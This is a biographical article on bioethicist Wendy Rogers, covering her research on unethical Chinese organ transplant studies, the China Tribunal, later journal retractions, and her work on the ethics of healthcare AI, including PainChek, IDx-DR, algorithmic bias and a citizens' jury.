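Women's Agenda overstated her team's findings in *The 4 women on Nature's 'People who mattered in Science in 2019'*, writing that they "prove" donors had not consented. The team had found that researchers did not report whether donors had consented. The same article said that the newspaper *The Australian* had recently named Rogers the country's research field leader in bioethics. The medical website Medscape also listed her among its 2019 Physicians of the Year. According to Flinders University, she was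 the only woman and the only Australian on the list.

### The China Tribunal

Meanwhile, the China Tribunal, a separate inquiry initiated by ETAC, was considering whether China was killing prisoners of conscience for their organs. Flinders University credits Rogers's work as chair of the advisory committee with leading to the inquiry. The British barrister Sir Geoffrey Nice chaired the seven-member panel, which had no legal powers. In 2019 the panel concluded unanimously, and beyond reasonable doubt, that prisoners of conscience in China had been killed for their organs and that this was a crime against humanity. It released its full judgement in March 2020.

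The evidence was largely circumstantial. Adnan Sharif, a kidney specialist in Birmingham, England, and secretary of the campaign group Doctors Against Forced Organ Harvesting, summarised the main parts of the case against China in *Why journals should stop publishing transplantation research from China* (2021). Hospitals had far more transplant beds and staff than the official number of operations required. They advertised very short waits and sometimes scheduled transplants in advance, which is possible with a deceased donor only if someone knows when the donor will die. Former prisoners described scans and tests that they did not medically need but that would help match organs, and some health workers supported their accounts.

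Sharif also doubted China's donation figures. The country reported 5,818 deceased donors in 2019, but only about 2.1 million people were on its donor register. In Britain, 26 million registered people had yielded 790 donors in a year. At that rate, China's register would have produced about 65. The comparison is not conclusive, because families can donate the organs of relatives who never registered, and half of Britain's donors had never registered. Sharif replied that public support for donation was low in China and that a single close relative could block a donation.

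Robertson and two colleagues also found that China's reported totals of voluntary donations since 2010 closely followed a simple quadratic equation, according to *China's organ donation figures appear to be falsified, study claims* (Wise, 2019). Real totals depend on deaths and family decisions, so they would normally vary more from year to year. A false total would conceal how many organs came from other sources, but finding it false would not show what those sources were.

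The Chinese government denies that anyone has killed prisoners of conscience for their organs, and dismisses foreign criticism as politically motivated or anti-Chinese. Its defenders point out that the critics rely on witnesses and inference and have no "smoking gun". They also accuse some Western surgeons and ethicists of holding outdated views of a system that China has reformed. *Legal Framework on Organ Donation and Transplantation in China* (2026) sets out the official account that volunteers have been the only legal source of deceased donors' organs since January 2015. The Transplantation Society, the international professional body, has supported China's denial. Sharif objected that the society relied on visits that China had organised to a handful of hospitals.

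The lack of direct proof carries less weight because China has not agreed to requests for inspection from the United Nations Committee Against Torture or Amnesty International. The American Public Health Association accepted the critics' case in *Building a Public Health Response to Organ Transplant Abuse in China* (2021), which stated that large-scale killing of prisoners of conscience for organs was continuing. Flinders University wrote that the tribunal's judgement had vindicated Rogers. The judgement supported the wider allegation but could not show where the organs in any of the 445 papers she studied came from.

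### Whether journals should publish the research

Rogers next used the tribunal's finding in an argument about what to do with existing unethical research. Doctors have long disagreed about whether to use it. Some say that using the results may help patients and cannot harm the victims any further, while others think that using them is itself a wrong to the victims. In *Against the use and publication of contemporary unethical research* (2020), Higgins, Rogers and colleagues accepted that there could be good reasons to use such research in some circumstances, but argued that these reasons fail when the abuse is still going on.

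They argued first that researchers fail to respect the victims when they treat the data as ordinary evidence. They also thought that publication weakens efforts to stop the abuse by rewarding researchers with citations and prestige, and that those who use the results become complicit in a continuing harm. The lead author was Wendy Higgins of Macquarie's philosophy department, and the others were Ballantyne and Wendy Lipworth, a bioethicist at the University of Sydney.

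They concluded that researchers and doctors should not use the published papers, journals should not publish new ones, and editors should retract those already in print. They argued that retraction matters even if everyone knows the research is suspect, because otherwise later researchers, doctors and policymakers can still rely on the data. *Clamping down on unethical research*, a summary for general readers by Rogers, Ballantyne and colleagues, called for an immediate moratorium on Chinese research into solid organ transplants. They said that nobody could currently verify that any of it used only volunteers' organs.

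Goldstein and Peterson (2020) wrote a commentary in the same issue of the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, titled *Is it unethical to publish data from Chinese transplant research?* They agreed that taking organs from Chinese prisoners without consent was a crime against humanity and that using data from unethical research was morally complex, but they had reservations about the argument for a moratorium and mass retraction.

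A moratorium would also exclude Chinese surgeons whose donors were volunteers, and would deprive patients elsewhere of anything useful those surgeons had learned. The argument for it also depends on the abuse being current. Many of the 445 papers describe transplants from before 2015. If China did end the practice that year, these papers are historical, and Higgins and her co-authors had accepted that using historical research may sometimes be justified. The case for retraction would then have to rest on the journals' own rules about consent and sourcing, which do not depend on what China is doing now.

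Other commentators supported a ban. They pointed out that ethics committees do not allow researchers to use data collected without the required approval, and that many courts exclude illegally gathered evidence. The comparison with courts works only if exclusion discourages the wrongdoing. Rogers had noted in 2017 that Chinese transplant doctors hoped to publish in prestigious English-language journals, so a ban might influence them, but it would have less influence on prison officials or on hospitals that earn money from transplants.

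Rogers and her co-authors replied in the same issue with a commentary on the importance of transparency. She and Robertson had already asked journals to publish what researchers told them about organ sources. Requiring this would be fairer to honest surgeons than a complete ban, but editors would need a way to check the answers, and Rogers and her co-authors believed that none existed.

### Retractions since 2020

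Chinese researchers provided the clearest confirmation of Rogers's suspicions. In 2008 *BMC Neurology* published a study of strokes and similar complications in people who received liver transplants at a Guangzhou hospital between 1996 and 2005. Ling, He and colleagues (2021) withdrew it in *Retraction Note*, stating that most of the transplanted organs in that period came from executed prisoners. Three of the four authors agreed to the retraction, and the fourth did not reply to the publisher.

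Progress was otherwise slow. Rogers and her colleagues had not followed up with the journals after publishing their review, and many editors did nothing. By October 2025, journals had retracted 44 of the 445 papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Despite new retractions, suspect organ transplant papers remain in the literature*. At least 17 others had carried expressions of concern since 2019 or 2020.

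Thirteen of the retractions came in 2025. *Clinics and Research in Hepatology and Gastroenterology*, an Elsevier journal, retracted eight liver papers on 10 October, and four Karger journals retracted the other five. None of the authors answered the journals' questions. Rogers thought the increase might be due to Simone Francis, an ETAC volunteer who had emailed all 173 journals named in the review in late 2024 and 2025. Elsevier said that ETAC had first contacted it in August 2023 and that its investigation was continuing.

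Rogers also told Retraction Watch that it was "deplorable" how many journals had left such papers in print. She said the organs belonged to prisoners of conscience who had not agreed to donate, and that taking the organs had killed them. This was a stronger claim than she and Robertson had made about the same papers in their review. The retractions since the review had strengthened the case that some organs came from executed prisoners, but had not shown that those prisoners were prisoners of conscience.

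Journals were still citing the review in 2026. In July the journal of the European Society for Organ Transplantation retracted a 2015 paper on emergency liver transplants performed between 2006 and 2010. The surgeons had operated at the same Guangzhou hospital as in the *BMC Neurology* study, and neither they nor the hospital would say who the donors were. In August *Molecular Oncology* withdrew a 2012 study of liver cancer patients who had received transplants between 2002 and 2007. The journal's editor and publishers explained in *Retraction* (2026) that all the operations took place before China had a voluntary donation programme, and that the authors had not answered questions about the donors. The editors had also found duplicated data in the paper's graphs, which gave them a separate reason to distrust its results.

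## Healthcare AI, research ethics guidelines and senior appointments, 2019 to 2026

While journals were retracting the first Chinese transplant papers, Rogers began working on healthcare AI, software that uses machine learning to help diagnose, screen, monitor or treat patients. Machine-learning programs find patterns in large numbers of examples, such as old X-rays, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In September 2019 Rogers spoke at a workshop on AI and medical ethics at the University of Warwick in England. Two of her regular co-authors also spoke: Heather Draper, from her Flinders years, and Stacy Carter, with whom she had written on overdiagnosis.

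Governments, companies and professional bodies had by then published dozens of sets of principles for AI, but few ethicists had looked closely at a medical AI product. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence clinical applications* (2021), Rogers, Draper and Carter examined two products that clinicians were already using, PainChek and IDx-DR. They worked from journal articles, regulators' documents and the companies' websites, and stopped collecting material on 30 March 2020. Rogers wrote up both products. Two of the three then analysed each one separately and discussed their differences until they agreed on a list of ethical issues.

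### PainChek and IDx-DR

People with severe dementia often cannot say that they are in pain, and carers who judge by eye may miss it. PainChek's developers hoped to make the judgement more objective. A carer films the resident's face with a phone, and the software checks for nine small movements associated with pain, such as a lowered brow or a wrinkled nose. The carer then answers 33 yes-or-no questions about the resident's voice, movement, behaviour, activity and physical condition. PainChek combines the 42 items into a score, where 7 to 11 means mild pain, 12 to 15 moderate, and 16 or more severe. The carer decides whether to give pain relief, and can repeat the test later to see whether it helped.

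The AI therefore supplies nine of the 42 items. The developers had not explained how they weighted the items. If each counts for one point, as the maximum of 42 suggests, the facial analysis alone could never put a resident above "mild". Rogers, Draper and Carter objected to the company's claim that PainChek used AI and other technology to "intelligently automate the pain assessment process". They thought such advertising encourages people to assume that a product provides better care because it is new.

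The evidence for PainChek was thin. Its developers had compared it with a paper form, the Abbey Pain Score, and found similar results. But they had built PainChek to overcome the form's limitations, so agreement with the form was a strange test of success. No study had more than 40 participants, and most of the people doing the scoring already knew the residents. Companies set up to sell the product had funded all but the first paper. There had been no independent evaluation, and no study had shown that residents received better pain relief. The Australian regulator had approved PainChek in its lowest risk class, which includes tongue depressors and requires little proof that a device works. In 2019 the federal government nevertheless granted the company $5 million, most of it for 100,000 licences for people with dementia in aged care.

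IDx-DR screens people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Fewer than half of diabetic patients have the recommended eye examinations, partly because the examinations usually require a separate appointment that may be far away. With IDx-DR, a staff member with four hours of training can photograph the patient's retinas at an ordinary doctor's surgery. One algorithm checks that the pictures are good enough. A second checks for signs such as small haemorrhages, and within a minute recommends either seeing a specialist or having another test in a year. No doctor interprets the pictures. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved IDx-DR, the first time it had approved an autonomous AI device.

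The main trial had 900 participants. Three experienced readers graded a fuller set of eye images without knowing IDx-DR's results. The software identified 87.2% of the cases the readers thought needed a specialist and cleared 90.7% of those they thought did not. If 200 of 1,000 patients had disease serious enough to refer, IDx-DR would miss about 26 of them and refer about 74 others unnecessarily. The manufacturer, IDx, paid for the trial, and several of the researchers had financial ties to it, but an outside firm managed the study and another kept the results from the company until the end. Two Dutch studies with more than 3,000 patients supported the findings.

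Rogers, Draper and Carter considered this evidence rigorous but still saw risks. An ophthalmologist who examines a diabetic patient may notice glaucoma, which IDx-DR cannot detect, so a patient with a clear result might go home falsely reassured. That patient might still be better off than with no examination. The company also said that IDx-DR would widen access and cut costs, but nobody had yet shown that it did either.

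IDx-DR also did better on training data, conflicts of interest and legal liability, but the two products had some gaps in common:

| What the authors looked for | PainChek | IDx-DR |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the training data | None | Yes, with attention to sex and race |
| Steps to limit conflicts of interest | None reported | Outside firms managed the trial and data |
| Legal liability for harm | No information | Company liable for accuracy, with caveats (announced after March 2020) |
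| Data storage | Amazon's cloud service | No information after the trial |
| Outcomes reported by patients | None | None |
| Patient or public involvement in development | No evidence | No evidence |
| Cost compared with usual care | No information | No information |

The two products also carried different privacy risks, which the word "privacy" alone does not distinguish. A leaked PainChek video would let anyone who knew the resident recognise her and learn that she had dementia, whereas few people could recognise someone from a photograph of her retina. It was also unclear who had consented for the participants in PainChek's trials, many of whom may have been unable to consent themselves.

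### The case for general principles

In 2019, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena reviewed 84 documents on AI ethics and found five principles in more than half of them: transparency, justice, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy. Rogers, Draper and Carter accepted that such principles covered many of the problems they had found, but thought general guidelines had paid too little attention to the other three: exaggerated claims, the absence of patients and the public from development, and the effect of AI on relationships between patients and those who care for them.

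They connected the exaggeration to money. Patients rely on clinicians to be honest, but companies that develop medical algorithms often compete for investment, which gives them different incentives. If patients have no say, developers may also choose problems that suit AI or promise a profit over those that matter most to patients. As for relationships, a carer who films a resident might look at her face more attentively than before, or might trust the score over what the resident says and does. Neither company had published anything on which was more likely.

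The first two of these omissions are less clear than the third. The paper's own summary of the guidelines says that transparency includes disclosing a product's evidence and limitations, as well as "public and stakeholder interactions". An ethicist relying only on that principle could have objected to PainChek's advertising and asked whether the company had consulted residents' families. Care relationships are a clearer gap, because people who write principles for banks and police forces as well as hospitals have little reason to think about them.

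General principles are also practical, because a developer can use them before there is a product to study and a regulator can hold every company to the same ones. Case analysis is too slow for ethicists to examine every new app. The makers of IDx-DR, which Digital Diagnostics has since renamed LumineticsCore, worked from principles. According to the company's *Newly published ethical guidelines for when a computer makes a clinical diagnosis*, Abramoff, Tobey and Char reviewed existing bioethical principles for AI, derived a framework from them and used the product as their case study. Abramoff has financial ties to the company, so this is not an independent endorsement. But the three also reported that the company accepted legal liability for its diagnoses, as a principle of responsibility would require.

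Rogers, Draper and Carter wanted to keep principles but have people make them specific enough that a product could fail to meet them, for instance by stating how much an AI system must reduce illness before anyone calls it beneficial. They also hoped other ethicists would study more products and build up an inventory of problems. Crew, Reidy and colleagues later did something similar for one disease, reviewing research published up to June 2024 on the ethics of diagnosing diabetic retinopathy with AI.

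Their reliance on public documents is a limitation, because a company that consulted patients but never wrote about it would look the same as one that ignored them. Still, a care home deciding whether to buy PainChek would have had much the same documents available.

### The Algorithm Will See You Now

Carter led a larger project on AI in diagnosis and screening, with Rogers as one of nine chief investigators. It began with a worry about breast screening. Carter told the University of Wollongong (2019) that Nehmat Houssami, a mammography researcher at the University of Sydney, feared that screening programmes might soon adopt AI while people treated it purely as a technical problem. The project bears on Rogers's earlier work on overdiagnosis, because an AI program that finds more small tumours may also find more harmless ones.

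The National Health and Medical Research Council funded the project, which ran from 2020 to 2023 according to Monash University's *Artificial Intelligence in Health*. The team included lawyers, clinicians, social scientists, health economists and data scientists. One member, Annette Braunack-Mayer, had co-written Rogers's textbook for GPs. The team chose breast cancer and cardiovascular disease as its main cases because machine learning was well developed in both. In Macquarie University's *The algorithm will see you now*, the team promises "an independent voice in a highly privatised and proprietary field".

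#### Interviews about biased algorithms

The team called an algorithm biased when its systematic errors unfairly favoured or disadvantaged some groups. One American program for diagnosing skin cancer, trained mainly on pictures of light skin, was about half as accurate for African Americans. Rogers had described a similar problem in 2004, when she complained that researchers tested treatments on people unlike many of those who would receive them.

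Rogers was the last author of *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* (Aquino, Carter and colleagues, 2023), a study of what people in the field thought about algorithmic bias. Yves Saint James Aquino, a doctor and bioethicist at Wollongong, interviewed 72 people by video or telephone, including 22 clinicians, 17 regulatory experts, 10 developers, 7 entrepreneurs and 3 patient representatives.

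Most agreed that bias was a real problem, but a small group denied it. One clinician argued that a scan looks the same whoever the patient is, and that "a rib fracture is a rib fracture". Aquino and colleagues replied that this was wrong about healthcare AI. In the United States, for example, patients from racial minorities more often attend hospitals with poorer imaging equipment, which affects the images available to train an algorithm.

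Another small group admitted the bias but thought it no worse than what patients already faced. They pointed out that doctors are biased too, and that an algorithm's bias can at least be measured. This is a better argument than denying the bias. If a hospital replaces a very biased doctor with a slightly biased program, its patients may be treated more fairly. But somebody has to measure both to know, and the same program may repeat its errors in many hospitals. Some of the people who made this argument also wanted action against bias.

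The interviewees also disagreed about whose job it was to reduce bias. Some developers said that its causes lay in society, outside science and technology. Aquino, Rogers and their co-authors responded with the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea that people can be responsible, without being to blame, for things they should have known or ought to be able to control. On this view, developers who did not create inequality in healthcare are still responsible for checking whether their own programs make it worse.

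The hardest disagreement was about whether to give an algorithm information such as a patient's race. Some researchers and developers wanted to leave it out, but this can still leave an algorithm biased. An American program for allocating extra care had no data on race, but it measured need by the past cost of a patient's care. Because the health system spent less on black patients, the program rated them as less needy than white patients who were no sicker. Including the information is also risky. One regulatory expert compared it to improving facial recognition for people with dark skin, which could lead the police to watch them more closely. Many interviewees were undecided, and Aquino and colleagues found no settled guidance to offer them.

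The researchers recruited interviewees through Twitter, mailing lists and direct invitations, and sought a range of opinions, so the study cannot show how common each view is in the industry. They did not record their interviewees' sex or race, so they could not tell whether either was related to views on bias.

#### A citizens' jury

The team's next study consulted the public, whose absence Rogers, Draper and Carter had criticised. In *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*, Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024) reported on a citizens' jury, a small group of ordinary people who study a question and make recommendations. An independent agency invited 6,000 randomly chosen households and selected 30 adults to reflect the population by age, gender, ancestry, education and place of residence. It excluded clinicians and people who worked on AI. The jurors spent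 15 days learning and talking online in March 2023, then met in Sydney for three days. Each received $1,015.

Four experts recorded talks for the jury. Rogers spoke on the risks and harms of healthcare AI, and Ian Scott of the University of Queensland spoke on its benefits. The other two explained how AI works in healthcare and how doctors currently screen and diagnose. Each expert checked the others' drafts, and all four answered the jurors' questions.

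The jury considered when, if ever, Australian health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. It did not want a ban, and its 15 recommendations went well beyond diagnosis. The jurors first asked for a national charter for healthcare AI, managed by an independent body whose chair had no ties to the health system or to investors. They wanted all Australians to have a right of access to healthcare AI, and patients to be able to refuse it. They also said that clinicians should train on a system before using it, and that health services should have to report how it performs, including any bad outcomes. The jurors encouraged the use of free, open-source software.

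Two of their demands would have been difficult for PainChek in 2020: independent review of the research behind a product, and proof that the product performs at least as well as current practice. The second would provide the kind of threshold that Rogers, Draper and Carter had found missing from general principles, though regulators would still need to decide how to measure current practice.

At least 24 jurors had to support each recommendation, and 13 of the 15 passed unanimously. Two jurors worried about extending the right of access beyond citizens and residents. One opposed a requirement for diverse training data because a specialised dataset might serve a minority group better.

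Only 109 eligible people responded to the 6,000 invitations, a rate of 1.8%, so the jurors were probably more interested in the subject than most Australians. Carter and colleagues acknowledged this, and added that other examples of medical AI might have led the jury to different conclusions. Rogers and the other three speakers also co-wrote the paper, although pairing her talk with Scott's gave the jurors both sides. The jury's conclusions are evidence of what a varied group of people can agree on after more than two weeks of study, which an opinion poll could not provide.

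In the accompanying editorial, *Artificial intelligence in health care*, Sullivan called the jury helpful but wrote that its real value would depend on acting on its recommendations and continuing to consult the public. Since then, the pressure has been to adopt AI faster. *Australia urged to accelerate a national roadmap for AI in health care* (2026), published on InSight+, the news site of the *Medical Journal of Australia*, describes a plan for the safe, effective and widespread use of AI across the health system. The jurors had also wanted wide access, but under strict conditions.

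### Policy roles and senior appointments

Rogers has co-chaired the safety, quality and ethics programme of the Australian Alliance for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare. She also helped found INFAIME, an international network on AI and medical ethics, according to an undated profile written after her 2019 ethics award. She was then leading a revision of Australia's guidelines for research on humans, which ethics committees use to decide whether a study may go ahead. She had previously served on the Australian Health Ethics Committee and written about how ethics committees treat vulnerable people.

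Flinders University gave Rogers an alumni award in 2020. In November 2021 the Australian Academy of the Humanities elected her a Fellow. The Academy calls fellowship the country's highest honour for achievement in the humanities. Its *Announcing 2021 Academy Fellows* (2021) cites her work in practical bioethics, moral philosophy and the philosophy of medicine, and on vulnerability and feminist ethics. The Academy elected 25 Fellows that day, including Susan Dodds, who had developed the account of vulnerability with Rogers and Catriona Mackenzie. In Macquarie University's *Meet our three new Australian Academy of the Humanities Fellows* (2021), Rogers said she hoped to take part in the Academy's policy work and to use the experience to mentor junior colleagues.

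By 2022 she also held the title of Distinguished Professor, which Macquarie University called a recent award in an interview that year. She told the interviewer that she was working on AI and on the marketing of surgical devices, and was a chief investigator at a national research centre for synthetic biology, where she studied the ethics of redesigning living organisms for human use. Asked about a proud moment, she chose her place on Nature's 10. AcademicJobs, a recruitment website, lists a service award from the International Association of Bioethics in the same year and names her as co-director of Macquarie's Ethics and Agency Research Centre.

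In July 2026 the centre's *Our people* page on Macquarie University's website still listed her as a Distinguished Professor and a supervisor of three theses. She supervised two of them with Katrina Hutchison, her co-author on surgical innovation, one on knowledge in medicine and the other on how universities in the Philippines silence survivors of sexual violence. The third was about individuals' moral responsibility for unjust social structures.
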